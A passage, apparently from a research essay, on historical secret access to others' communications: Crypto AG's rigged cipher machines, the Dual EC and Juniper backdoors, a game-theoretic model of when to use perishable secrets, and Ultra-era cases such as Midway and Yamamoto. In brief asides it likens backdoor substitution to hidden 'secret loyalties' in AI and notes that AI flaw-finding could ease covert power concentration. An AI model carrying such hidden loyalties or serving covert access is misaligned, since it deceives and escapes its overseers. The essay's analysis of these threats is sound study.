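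They were right to worry, because that year the former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and were having it weaken the machines it exported. The police consulted the army's signals office, which wanted to examine a suspect machine from abroad but didn't get one until 1982. In 1983 it reported that the circuits didn't match the user documentation, but that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. So even an accurate tip from a very senior insider and a technical examination failed to expose the operation. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and cooperated with it, and had left for reasons of conscience.

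Others found the flaws without help. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli discovered that anyone who had 100 characters of a message in both plain and enciphered form could break the firm's new flagship series. His colleague Mengia Caflisch designed a machine the NSA couldn't break, and the firm had built 50 before the NSA could intervene. The agencies allowed these to be sold because the buyers were banks.

The agencies then recruited a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell-Ove Widman, as the firm's scientific adviser. He knew the secret, and the engineers respected him enough to accept his changes to their designs. His replacement for the flagship cipher, released in 1981, resisted the kind of attack Spörndli had found, but the NSA could still read messages as easily as before.

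### A president, a salesman and the newspapers

Outsiders also came close to discovering the secret access. Friedman had left his papers to a library in Virginia, and two writers used them to write about his dealings with Hagelin. The second, the journalist James Bamford, named Crypto AG in 1982. The firm dismissed this as rumour.

President Reagan took a larger risk in April 1986, after a bomb killed American soldiers in a West Berlin discotheque. To justify air strikes on Libya, he described on television the messages that Tripoli and its mission in East Berlin had exchanged before and after the attack. He didn't say how he knew, but there were few ways he could have known, and the Washington Post reported the next day that the United States had intercepted and decoded Libyan cables. The wartime Ultra rules would have required another plausible source before he used the intelligence.

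Iran, another Crypto AG customer, questioned the firm's salesman Hans Bühler about its machines after the bombing but kept using them. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic.

In March 1992 Iran arrested Bühler in Tehran. The charges didn't mention rigged machines, so the arrest doesn't necessarily mean that Iran had discovered the flaw. The CIA later thought that Iran had probably wanted a hostage to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. Iran held Bühler for nine months. The BND paid his $1 million bail after the White House refused to let the CIA contribute half.

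Bühler came home in January 1993, and the firm dismissed him within months. He contacted former colleagues, Frutiger among them, and told journalists that the machines had back doors. In 1994 the federal police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the firm. Only two could report alleged tampering, and the rest had heard rumours. The police never established who owned the company, partly because Swiss military intelligence knew but didn't tell them.

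The Baltimore Sun published a long investigation of Crypto AG in December 1995, citing the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola that listed an NSA mathematician among the participants. Crypto AG blamed disgruntled employees. By 2020, the story had been in print for so long that Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, thought only the documents were new.

### Why customers kept buying

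Many of the buyers couldn't check whether the machines were secure, because most governments lacked the mathematicians needed to design a sound cipher or find the flaw in a bad one. Dover and Aldrich stress how much these governments trusted Swiss neutrality and engineering instead.

Some customers stayed even after finding flaws. The Argentine navy found the weakness in the flagship series in June 1979 and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires. He offered an NSA fix on the spot, and the navy accepted it. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina learned that its communications had been broken. Widman went to explain, blaming an old voice scrambler and insisting that the digital machines were secure. The Argentines believed him and bought more equipment.

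These customers had evidence of particular flaws, and Crypto AG had an answer to each. An engineer who reports a weakness and gets back a machine that resists his attack will tend to conclude that the supplier is competent and honest. To infer a plot, he would have to compare his findings with those of Syria, Egypt and Yugoslavia, and governments don't usually tell each other that their ciphers are bad. The machines also probably protected messages from neighbours with modest codebreaking ability, which many buyers considered the more pressing threat.

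Leaving Crypto AG wasn't easy either. The agencies influenced many other manufacturers and ran smear campaigns against Gretag, a competitor. Egypt eventually lost patience with Crypto AG and bought from an Austrian firm, Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled at the time. Most of the victims kept quiet even after 2020. Swissinfo suggests that commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence.

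### Why Germany left and the CIA stayed

Crypto AG's two owners had always wanted somewhat different things. The BND had a small budget and used its share of the profits to pay for other operations, whereas the CIA mostly cared about the intelligence. By the late 1980s the profits had gone. Germany was also drawing closer to the European partners whose messages the Americans wanted to read. German intelligence chiefs had repeatedly voiced moral qualms about the operation and gone ahead anyway (Dobson, 2020, *Operation Rubicon*). The Bühler affair seems to have decided the matter, because it made exposure look likely and this threatened to embarrass Bonn more than Washington.

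The two sides agreed on terms in December 1993. The CIA bought the German half for about $17 million and became sole owner in June 1994. It kept the firm until 2018, by which time the business was much less useful to the agency. By then, strong ciphers were public standards that anyone could run in software, and fewer governments needed to buy special machines. Crypto AG sold its international business to a Swedish entrepreneur and its Swiss business to its own managers.

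### When someone else uses the same access

The CIA and BND were never the only ones able to exploit the weakened ciphers, because anyone who understood the weakness could use it. When the Argentine navy found the flaw in 1979, it wanted to learn how to read its neighbours' messages and asked Crypto AG not to warn those countries. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help the British break Argentina's ciphers during the Falklands War, so Dutch naval codebreakers showed them how. Starting in 1993, Swiss intelligence tried to break the weakened exports itself, though it later depended on American consent for the technical details. BND officers say that after the sale the Americans altered some of the ciphers so that Germany could no longer read them, and that Swedish intelligence helped Germany regain access, but according to the CIA's account, it kept sharing the results.

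A better design would work only for someone who knew a particular secret. Dual EC appears to have been an attempt at this. It was a method of generating random numbers that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006 with the NSA's backing. Computers make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys. Dual EC relied on two constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. In the arithmetic of the curve, P = dQ for some number d. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from P and Q, but whoever chose the constants could have picked d first and used it to calculate P from Q. That person could then predict the generator's output after seeing a short stretch of it.

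Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it knew d, but in 2013 newspapers reported that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and later withdrew it.

The American company Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its firewalls, with its own Q. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Outside researchers compared old and new versions and found that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, about three years before Juniper noticed. Whoever chose the new Q could presumably decrypt private traffic passing through the affected firewalls, whose users included US government agencies.

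An intruder who can rewrite a company's software can add a weakness without relying on an existing one, but a new back door is extra code that does something odd, and a reviewer might ask what it is for. Here the intruder could take over a mechanism already in the product by changing one apparently meaningless number, Q, and the firewalls still worked normally. The original designers' secret protected them against people who wanted to calculate d, but not against people who could replace Q. A similar substitution is a worry with secret loyalties in AI, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group.

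### How close this came to universal access

Crypto AG is the closest anyone is known to have come to universal access. Ultra gave access to the ciphers of a few enemies for a few years, whereas Crypto AG's owners could read the messages of allies, neutrals and rivals on several continents, and could often continue after a target upgraded its equipment. Few people knew how the operation worked. Within the State Department, according to Dover and Aldrich, only the Secretary of State was cleared to know.

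The Crypto AG operation fell far short of covert power concentration, because the weak machines let the agencies read messages but not control anyone's systems. Someone still had to intercept each message. A new weakness reached a customer only when it bought new equipment, and the agencies needed the cooperation of executives, mathematicians and at least two large electronics companies. An AI that could find flaws in the systems people already use would remove much of this work, since its controller wouldn't have to sell them compromised equipment.

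The targets also differed. Dobson notes that the operation was aimed at the communications of states, not citizens. American officials had their own cipher machines and no reason to buy Crypto AG's, so a faction in Washington could not have used the operation to read the messages of Congress or the generals.

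## When to use a secret that use may destroy

When President Reagan described Libya's messages on television in 1986, he put one of the NSA's most productive sources at risk to justify air strikes on one country. The source survived, but he couldn't have known that it would. Anyone with secret access must similarly choose between using it for a gain now, which may end the access, and saving it for something more important, in which case it may expire unused.

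In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) argued that cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons all raise the same question of when to risk them. He illustrated it with a dice game. Its payoffs match rules under which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can either accept the roll, which pays $3 per spot and ends the game, or pay to roll again. Accepting the first roll wins $7 on average. Holding out for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, the most that any such rule can win. But holding out for a six is worse than not waiting at all. It loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, which cost $21, and a six pays only $18.

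### The value of a secret

Waiting carries a different risk for the holder of a secret, because the access may disappear in the meantime. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) includes this risk in its model of attacks on computer networks. In each period, say a year, the holder learns the current stakes, meaning how much it would gain by using the access now. It doesn't know the future stakes, but it knows how often large and small ones tend to come up.

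Stealth, S, and persistence, P, are the chances that the access will still work next year if the holder uses it now or leaves it alone, respectively. The discount factor, w, is what a gain next year is worth relative to the same gain today, typically about 0.9. (Axelrod and Iliev call w the discount rate.)

The holder picks a threshold, T, and uses the access whenever the stakes are at least that high. Let q be the chance that they are, and G the average stake when they are. In the original notation these are Pr(s ≥ T) and G(T). The value of the access, V, is then everything the holder can expect to gain from it, now and later:

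V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

Let V be the value of the access at the start of a year, and let w be the weight the holder gives next year's value relative to this year's. With probability q, the holder uses the access during the year, gains G, and keeps the access with probability S. Otherwise it gains nothing that year and keeps the access with probability P. Access that survives is worth V again next year, so V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV. Solving for V gives V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

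Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by calculating V for each possible one, but there is a shortcut. When the stakes are exactly at the best threshold, the holder should be indifferent between using the access, which is worth T + wSV, and waiting, which is worth wPV. Therefore:

T = w(P − S)V

Using the access raises the risk of losing it by P − S. The holder should therefore use it when the immediate gain is larger than that extra risk multiplied by what the access would be worth next year.

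### Why a short-lived secret gets used sooner

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the holder cares as much about next year as this year, so w = 1. Then q = 1 − T and G = (1 + T)/2, and the two equations give the best threshold for any P and S.

| Persistence (P) | Stealth (S) | Best threshold (T) | Value (V) | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
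| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 2.68 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 1.8 |

With P = 0.9 and S = 0.5, the holder should let half its opportunities pass. If it used the access every time, V would be only 1. If it waited for stakes of 0.9 or more, V would fall to about 0.68, because the access would expire unused almost half the time.

Raising stealth to 0.8 lowers the threshold, because the holder's access will probably survive being used and so can be used for smaller opportunities. Lowering persistence to 0.6 reduces the threshold even further, because the secret will probably be lost soon whatever the holder does, and holding back would preserve little. The holder's best policy is then to act on nine opportunities out of ten, though an outsider might think this reckless.

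Waiting makes more sense when the stakes vary widely. A thief with stolen credit card numbers gains about the same from them on any day, so Axelrod and Iliev expect him to use them immediately and for as long as he can. In international politics, a few events matter far more than the rest, which favours waiting. In one of their examples, a die roll sets the stakes, and with P = 0.8, S = 0.4 and w = 0.9, the best policy is to act on a three or higher. If the six faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy is to wait for a roll of four or higher.

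In a footnote to the 1979 paper, Axelrod points out that if a secret faces a constant yearly risk of expiring, it is more likely to expire before the next important event in peacetime than in wartime, because such events are rarer in peacetime. A holder who expects a long peace therefore has a reason to use the secret for lesser aims, such as influencing what weapons a rival buys.

Persistence also depends on how many other people are looking for the same flaw. Axelrod and Iliev argue that the growing market for zero-days makes each one less persistent, because someone else may find the flaw and sell it to the target. Holders should therefore use them sooner. AI systems that are good at finding flaws would presumably have the same effect.

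Someone with persistent access that is easy to detect once used has good reason to wait until the stakes are very high. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a possible target is safe. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

### Stuxnet and three other cases

Axelrod and Iliev's main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four zero-days, which they take as a sign of low persistence. If each had a 90 percent chance of lasting another year, for example, the chance that all four would last would be 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. Stuxnet was also designed to be stealthy. It made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, hid this from the control panel, and escaped detection for 17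 months. Finally, delaying an Iranian bomb was worth most before Iran could build one. All three factors favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. The attack probably delayed Iran by about six months.

In 2012 Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with malware that spread to 30,000 workstations. The attack was not very stealthy, and the company finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the timing to the stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show quickly that it would respond to Stuxnet.

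Chinese military espionage against American companies is harder to explain, because it went on for years when nothing especially important was at stake and the victims often noticed. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the Chinese may have expected their methods to stop working soon, or expected some victims to be slow to notice. China denied the espionage.

The fourth case involved trade rather than computers. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands, and China, which supplied 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports, stopped exporting them. Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China couldn't do this again. China's hold on the market could have lasted for years if China had not used it, and using it was bound to alert everyone. Axelrod and Iliev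 conclude that China acted too early and for too little.

These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it. High stakes, high stealth or low persistence can each explain early use, and an outsider can usually find at least one of them after the fact. Only in the rare-earth case did the government's behaviour differ from the model's prediction, and there Axelrod and Iliev blame the government rather than the model. They may well be right, but explaining the mismatch this way means that none of the four cases could have counted against the model.

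### Where the assumptions fail

The model's weakest assumption is that the secret's holder knows the current stakes. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes are too poorly defined to be useful, and that in a polarized government every situation seems to have high stakes. They add that the model draws each year's stakes independently, although a crisis today usually makes a crisis tomorrow more likely. Axelrod had partly conceded this in 1979, noting that a fixed threshold need not be the best policy in a broader class of models.

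Paulson and Griffin also object that the model ignores the damage from being caught, such as the harm to relations with Germany after the exposure of American spying on Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. To include it, suppose that whenever use ends the access, exposure also does the holder damage L. The threshold becomes w(P − S)V + (1 − S)L. In the example with S = 0.5, if L were 2, twice the largest possible gain, the holder should never use the access.

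Paulson and Griffin's own model replaces stakes with explicit gains and losses. If these stay constant or fade steadily, the holder should act either immediately or never. If the gains fluctuate randomly, the best time to act varies widely. But Paulson and Griffin picked the best moment in each simulation after seeing the whole run, which no real holder can do.

In the model, use is also all or nothing, but the Allies in the Second World War could choose how to act on a decrypt and how much to give up for cover. A holder can therefore gain stealth by giving up some of the benefit of each use. In the table, raising S from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the value of the access from 1.25 to 2.68. Cover that achieved this would be worthwhile even if it halved every gain, since the access would still be worth 1.34. The Allies gave up far less than half when they flew a reconnaissance plane before each attack.

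S is also unlikely to stay constant. A target that has already suffered several suspicious losses needs less evidence from the next one, so the tenth use is probably more likely to expose the secret than the first. The risk also starts at different points for different kinds of access. A codebreaker risks exposure only when someone acts on a decrypt, whereas an intruder in a computer network risks it merely by exploring the network.

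### The decision to shoot down Yamamoto

On 14 April 1943 American listening stations picked up a message in JN-25, the Japanese navy's main operational code. It contained the timetable for Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's visit four days later to bases on and near Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. Yamamoto commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to *Operation Vengeance* (Cox 2018), the message also gave the number of aircraft, two bombers and six fighters.

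American fighters on Guadalcanal could just reach Yamamoto. But reading the JN-25 code had given the US Navy advance knowledge of Japanese plans before Midway, and an ambush this precise might persuade the Japanese to replace the code. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, discussed the attack with his intelligence officer, Commander Edwin Layton, who had known Yamamoto personally and thought no other Japanese admiral came close to him. According to HistoryNet, Nimitz decided the risk was worth taking because Japan had nobody of comparable stature to replace Yamamoto. Layton believed Nimitz made the decision alone, and Cox finds no documentary evidence that President Roosevelt took part.

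Suppose Nimitz thought the ambush would add a one in ten chance of losing the code. Under Axelrod and Iliev's rule, he should have gone ahead if killing Yamamoto was worth more than a tenth of everything the code would otherwise yield for the rest of the war. Nobody could have put a number on either value. Still, the rule shows why it mattered who would succeed Yamamoto, because killing an admiral whose deputy was just as good would have gained little. It also shows why the decision was hard. The Japanese had changed parts of JN-25 on 1 April and the Americans were soon reading much of it again, so the code had a good chance of staying readable if they didn't risk it on the ambush. That was a reason to wait, but Yamamoto might never come so close again.

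Nimitz also tried to reduce the risk that the Japanese would learn their code had been broken. He and Layton prepared a cover story that Australian coastwatchers, who reported on Japanese movements from behind enemy lines, had provided the tip. He asked Admiral William Halsey, who was responsible for the operation, to make it "appear fortuitous". On 18 April sixteen fighters intercepted the flight, shot down both bombers and killed Yamamoto. For several weeks afterwards the Americans kept sending fighters to the same area, so the ambush would look like a lucky patrol.

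The Americans then nearly gave the secret away themselves. One of the pilots, Captain Thomas Lanphier, announced the kill over an open radio channel before he landed. In May the censors stopped an Associated Press story that American intelligence had trailed Yamamoto for five days. Major John Mitchell, who led the mission, testified in September that at least a dozen people with no part in it had been in the room for the briefing. He also testified that a hotel clerk in Los Angeles had asked Lanphier whether he was the man who shot Yamamoto down. His testimony is in the same file as the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Security of Ultra Secret Information* (1943), an October letter of complaint about "extreme laxness". So keeping the secret depended on the discretion of servicemen across the island as well as on what the Japanese would infer from the ambush.

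The code survived anyway. Layton later wrote that there was never a sustained period when the Americans couldn't read the main JN-25 system. An American officer who questioned Japanese naval officers after the war found that they had suspected an ambush but had apparently never seriously considered that the enemy was reading their codes. HistoryNet calls this incomprehensible, though German investigators had made a similar mistake about Enigma. The code's survival doesn't prove that the risk was small, since a gamble with even odds succeeds half the time.

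It is also unclear how much the Americans gained. Cox reports that Yamamoto's death was a major blow to the Japanese navy's morale, much as Layton had predicted. But some American intelligence officials thought killing him had been a serious blunder. Yamamoto had opposed war with the United States and had the emperor's respect, and they believed he might have been the one man who could persuade the emperor to end the war sooner. That is speculation, but if they were right, Nimitz risked revealing that the Americans had broken the code for a killing that left the Allies worse off.

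## What secret access achieved in war and diplomacy

A year before the ambush over Bougainville, reading the same Japanese code had helped Admiral Nimitz defeat Yamamoto's much larger fleet. In May 1942 Japan had ten aircraft carriers in the Pacific to the US Navy's three. Nimitz learned from decrypts where the Japanese would attack and approximately when. He still had to find enough ships, get them there in time, and overrule colleagues who thought he was being fooled.

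### Midway

Yamamoto planned to seize Midway, a small American base northwest of Hawaii, and to destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. *A Priceless Advantage*, a volume of the NSA's United States Cryptologic History, follows the codebreakers week by week as they worked out this plan from partial information. Nimitz reported in late May that his listeners copied about 60 percent of the possible messages and his codebreakers could read about 40 percent of those, or 24 percent of the total.

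The Japanese messages called the target "AF". Codebreakers in Hawaii and Australia were sure this meant Midway, but in Washington some analysts thought it was Samoa, Hawaii or the West Coast. According to a famous story, the codebreakers in Hawaii settled the matter by having Midway radio, in plain language, that it was running out of water. The NSA volume finds no direct evidence that anyone arranged this, but the Australian station decrypted a Japanese report that AF had only two weeks' water left.

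General Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, advised Nimitz to plan for what the Japanese could do rather than what they seemed to intend. This was sensible, because if the messages were a deception, defending Midway would leave Hawaii exposed. Nimitz assigned an officer to argue against the intelligence at every opportunity, but never heard a good enough reason to change his mind. On 25 May the codebreakers solved the Japanese cipher for dates and predicted an attack on Midway on 4 June. Nimitz based his timetable on that date, over objections from his own staff. On 27 May the Japanese changed their main cipher, and the Americans could read almost nothing sent after that.

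Nimitz had already ordered his carriers back from the South Pacific. One of them, the *Yorktown*, reached Pearl Harbor on 27 May with battle damage and left for Midway three days later. Yamamoto had spread more than 200 ships across the North Pacific, sending some to attack the Aleutian Islands off Alaska. On the morning of 4 June he had four carriers near Midway with 229 aircraft. Nimitz had three carriers with 234 aircraft, and another 110 aircraft on the island. The NSA quotes General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, as saying that without cryptanalysis the American forces would have been "3,000 miles out of place".

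The codebreakers could contribute little to the battle itself, because the Japanese carriers kept radio silence. A patrol plane found them that morning. American torpedo bombers attacked first and lost most of their aircraft without scoring a hit. Dive-bombers then wrecked three carriers within minutes and destroyed the fourth later that day. Some American squadrons never found the Japanese fleet. If the others had missed it too, Nimitz could have lost the battle despite having the same intelligence.

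Rear Admiral Robert Theobald, who was defending Alaska, received similar intelligence about the attack on the Aleutians. He suspected a Japanese trick and put his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak, too far from Attu and Kiska to oppose the Japanese when they occupied the islands. He might not have been able to stop them even if he had been closer.

### Steering convoys around the U-boats

Convoy routing was the simplest use of decrypts because it didn't require the Allies to fight. If the Admiralty knew where a line of U-boats was waiting, it could order a convoy to go around.

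Bletchley Park broke the German navy's Enigma at the beginning of June 1941 and read it with little delay until the end of January 1942. Hinsley (1992), the official historian, reports in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June, and 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year, even though more of them were at sea. He cites a calculation that reading Enigma saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. The fall in the monthly average accounts for just under a million of those tons (162,000 × 6). The rest depends on an estimate of how much a growing U-boat fleet would otherwise have sunk.

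The Germans also moved 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean during those months, which must have helped. Hinsley gives Ultra some credit for that move too, because the Germans were reacting to shipping losses there that decrypts had helped cause.

Bletchley Park broke a new U-boat key in December 1942, after months of being unable to read it, and sinkings fell again. But by March 1943 there were so many U-boats in the North Atlantic that the Allies could no longer route convoys around them. Losses that month nearly reached a level that, if sustained, would have disrupted Britain's supplies.

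The Allies then began hunting the U-boats near the convoys, and by the end of May 1943 had driven them out of the North Atlantic. Knowing where the U-boats were had been enough while the convoys had empty sea to escape into, but now the Allies also needed the means to sink them: more escorts, long-range aircraft to cover the middle of the ocean, better radar, direction-finding sets on the escorts, and small aircraft carriers. Hinsley thinks Ultra alone made the earlier evasive routing succeed, but calls it only one factor in the 1943 victory, though an enormously influential one.

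### Checking the D-Day deceptions

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies tried to persuade the Germans that the main invasion would come near Calais. They invented an army group in southeast England and supported the story with double agents, dummy equipment and fake radio traffic. Anyone running a deception like this normally can't ask the target whether he believes it, and if he doesn't, repeating the story will only make him more suspicious.

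Decrypts let the Allies check where the Germans expected them to land. Until the end of 1943 the German forces in the west mostly used telephone and telegraph lines, so there was little to intercept. Early in 1944 Bletchley Park began to get more, including messages between Berlin and Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the commander in the west. The Allies also read reports that the Japanese embassy in Berlin sent to Tokyo. In one, the ambassador wrote that Hitler had told him in late May to expect diversions elsewhere before the main landing across the Strait of Dover.

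Decrypts in May showed that the Germans increasingly suspected Normandy and were sending reinforcements there. But according to Hinsley, they also showed that the Germans remained deeply uncertain about where and when the Allies would land. The Allies could therefore keep the deception going, and still had time to change their plans for the landings on and behind Utah beach.

Before the invasion, the Allies estimated the number, identity and location of the 58 German divisions in the west, with only two errors that mattered. They knew a tank division had moved to the Caen area but not its exact location, and they missed an infantry division on the coast. The first error was the decisive reason they failed to take Caen in the first two days, and the second delayed them at Omaha and Gold beaches. These errors suggest how much harm mistakes about many more divisions could have done. Even with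 this intelligence, the landings would have been impossible without control of the sea and air, which the Allies already had.

### Crete, where the defenders knew the plan

The best counterexample is Crete, which the Germans captured from the air in May 1941. Major-General Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealander commanding the island's defence, learned of Ultra on 30 April. Within a week he had the probable date of the attack and a list of the parachutists' targets, including the airfield at Maleme. He had 42,547 men, according to Stubbs's *Indefensible?*, and the Germans could not bring tanks on the first day.

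Yet Freyberg's subordinates assigned only 620 of the Maleme sector's 7,702 New Zealand troops, about 8 percent, to the immediate defence of the airfield. Most of the others were to the south and east, and the ground west of the river beside the airfield was almost undefended. During the first night the battalion commander at Maleme withdrew from the hill above the airfield because he wrongly believed the Germans had overrun two of his companies. Neighbouring battalions had orders to counter-attack if the Germans got a foothold, but they hadn't seen his signal rockets. The Germans took the hill unopposed the next morning and could then fly in reinforcements.

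Historians have argued ever since about whether Freyberg misunderstood his intelligence. Several British historians say he misread an Ultra signal and delayed the crucial counter-attack because he expected a landing from the sea. In a 1991 letter to The Spectator, *The truth about Crete*, his son replied that Freyberg knew the initial assault would come entirely by air, but that his superior, General Wavell, didn't let him act on it. The rules for protecting Ultra were strict enough to make this possible. But Stubbs finds that Freyberg's written orders of 3 May already drew heavily on Ultra, so the rules can't have stopped him from using it altogether.

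NZHistory's *The Controversies* argues that the misread signal is too simple an explanation. The counter-attack involved only two battalions against Germans who had received fresh troops, and might well have failed even if it had started on time. The Germans also had overwhelming control of the air, though Stubbs thinks people exaggerated this afterwards to excuse the army, and points out that Freyberg had told Churchill he wasn't in the least anxious about an airborne attack.

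Hinsley argues that foreknowledge still allowed the defenders to make the German victory Pyrrhic, and Hitler never again attempted an airborne invasion on that scale. But it didn't save the island, because a battalion commander who didn't know where his own companies were could do little with the knowledge of which airfield the Germans wanted.

### Japan's hole card

In diplomacy, secret access is most useful in bargaining, because a negotiator who knows the least the other side will accept can judge when to hold out. The best-known example is the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships.

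The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Naval Conference by proposing that Japan should have six tons of battleships for every ten American and ten British. Japan wanted seven. A small American codebreaking bureau in New York, run by Herbert Yardley, was reading the Japanese delegation's cables. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) sets out the instructions that Tokyo sent on 28 November. The delegates were to try for 10:7, then 10:6.5. If that failed, they could accept 10:6, provided that Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers agreed to limit their Pacific fortifications. They were to avoid accepting Hughes's original proposal if at all possible.

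Yardley's staff of fourteen had decoded the cable by 2 December. Tokyo gave up its demand for 10:7 about a week later. Yardley later compared having the decoded message to seeing an opponent's face-down card in stud poker, according to the NSA article *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*.

The gain from the decrypts was smaller than it may seem. The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 10:6. At 10:7 Japan would have had 52,500 tons more, enough for one and a half battleships of the maximum permitted size. In *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, Ferris (2015) writes that naval officers on both sides thought this might decide a war. But he thinks Japan might have accepted 10:6 anyway, since Britain and the United States both insisted on it and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit. If, say, there was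 a one in four chance that Hughes would have given way without the decrypts, they gained him about 13,000 tons on average, less than half a battleship.

Markle is similarly sceptical and argues that the decrypts mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided. The dates support this. Hughes told his ambassador in Tokyo on 27 November that he would stand by his original proposal, five days before anyone in Washington could have read the famous cable. The idea of trading the ratio for a limit on fortifications wasn't much of a secret, because Admiral Kato, the leading Japanese delegate, discussed it with the British on 1 December and agreed that they could tell Hughes.

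Hughes probably gained more from the decrypts in the later negotiations over which islands the fortification limits would cover. In January he could read Kato's cables urging Tokyo to accept the British and American position. He held firm and asked for Okinawa to be included as well. Tokyo gave in, but got the Aleutians included in return.

It is also unclear who won the negotiations. Hughes promised not to fortify Guam and the Philippines, and Congress would never have paid for those fortifications anyway. But The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this promise left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The United States then declined to fund its side of the ratio that Yardley's cables had helped Hughes win, and Ferris estimates that its real position fell almost to 5-4-3.

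Britain fared even worse at the London Naval Conference of 1930, although its codebreakers were better than Yardley's and could apparently read the messages of the American, French, Italian and Japanese delegations. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, cared more about winning American support for disarmament than about keeping Britain's naval lead, and had already conceded many of the American demands. Ferris writes that diplomatic intelligence usually provides excellent information about unimportant issues.

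### The Walker ring: an advantage without a war

Moscow had a much larger naval intelligence advantage during the Cold War but never got to use most of it. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling cipher keys to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in the late 1960s. He and the relatives and friend he recruited kept passing secrets to the Soviets for about 17 years. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with cipher machines on board, which probably helped the Soviets use the keys. A KGB defector later said the Soviets had read more than a million American messages.

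The US director of naval intelligence told a court that Walker's spying could have helped the Soviet Union win a war between the superpowers. That is plausible, since the Soviets might have been able to find American submarines and carriers while the Americans still trusted their ciphers. But it is far from certain. Walker met his handlers only occasionally, so in a war they would have needed a faster way to get current keys. Soviet commanders would also have needed the decrypts within hours, and ships or aircraft near enough to act on them.

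The main known benefit came in peacetime, when the spy ring prompted the Soviets to make their submarines quieter. A state can therefore benefit from an intelligence advantage without fighting, but in this case it took years of engineering and shipbuilding. American admirals worried most about the advantage the Soviets would have had in a war, which never happened.

### How much did Ultra shorten the war?

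The most quoted estimate of how much Ultra shortened the Second World War is two to four years, which Harry Hinsley gave in a Cambridge seminar, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993). A British Academy memoir reports a more cautious view from him, that without the intelligence effort the war would certainly have lasted one year longer and might have lasted as much as two.

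In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley rejects the claim that Ultra won the war by itself. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none, as far as he knew. He argues that once the United States had entered the war, the Allies would have won eventually even without Ultra, but later. Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, delaying the conquest of North Africa by at least a year. The U-boats would have slowed the build-up of men and supplies in Britain, and the Normandy landings might have had to wait until 1946. By then the Germans would have finished their coastal defences and introduced jet aircraft and much better U-boats.

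Hinsley called this kind of counterfactual history a difficult, "not to say a dubious" exercise, and thought it safe only if historians stayed close to what had happened. This becomes harder the further his argument goes. Germany surrendered in May 1945, so another two to four years would have extended the war to between 1947 and 1949. The United States had atomic bombs by the summer of 1945, and the Soviet army might have reached Berlin without a landing in France. Hinsley acknowledged both problems and said nobody could answer them. He makes a good case that Ultra brought forward the invasion of France, but a much weaker one that it brought forward the end of the war by the same amount.

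The military historian John Keegan was more sceptical. In *Intelligence in War* (2003) he argued that intelligence can help a commander but seldom decides a war, which is ultimately a contest of force and will. Crete was one of his main examples, and he stressed the role of chance in the American victory at Midway.

Hinsley and Keegan partly agree. Hinsley also thought that Ultra was rarely decisive in the fighting in Sicily and Italy, and that it contributed less to the victory at El Alamein in October 1942 than Britain's advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. Keegan's examples are good evidence against the view that knowledge wins battles by itself, but weaker evidence against Hinsley's claim about the Atlantic in 1941, where the benefit came from avoiding battles.

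### Forces, time and decisions

The successes needed quite different things from the people who had the intelligence.

| Success | Forces or leverage | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | Three carriers and an island air base | Almost three weeks to bring the carriers back and prepare | Nimitz trusted the decrypts over his critics |
| Atlantic routing, 1941 | Enough empty sea to avoid the U-boats | Decrypts with little delay | The Admiralty diverted convoys |
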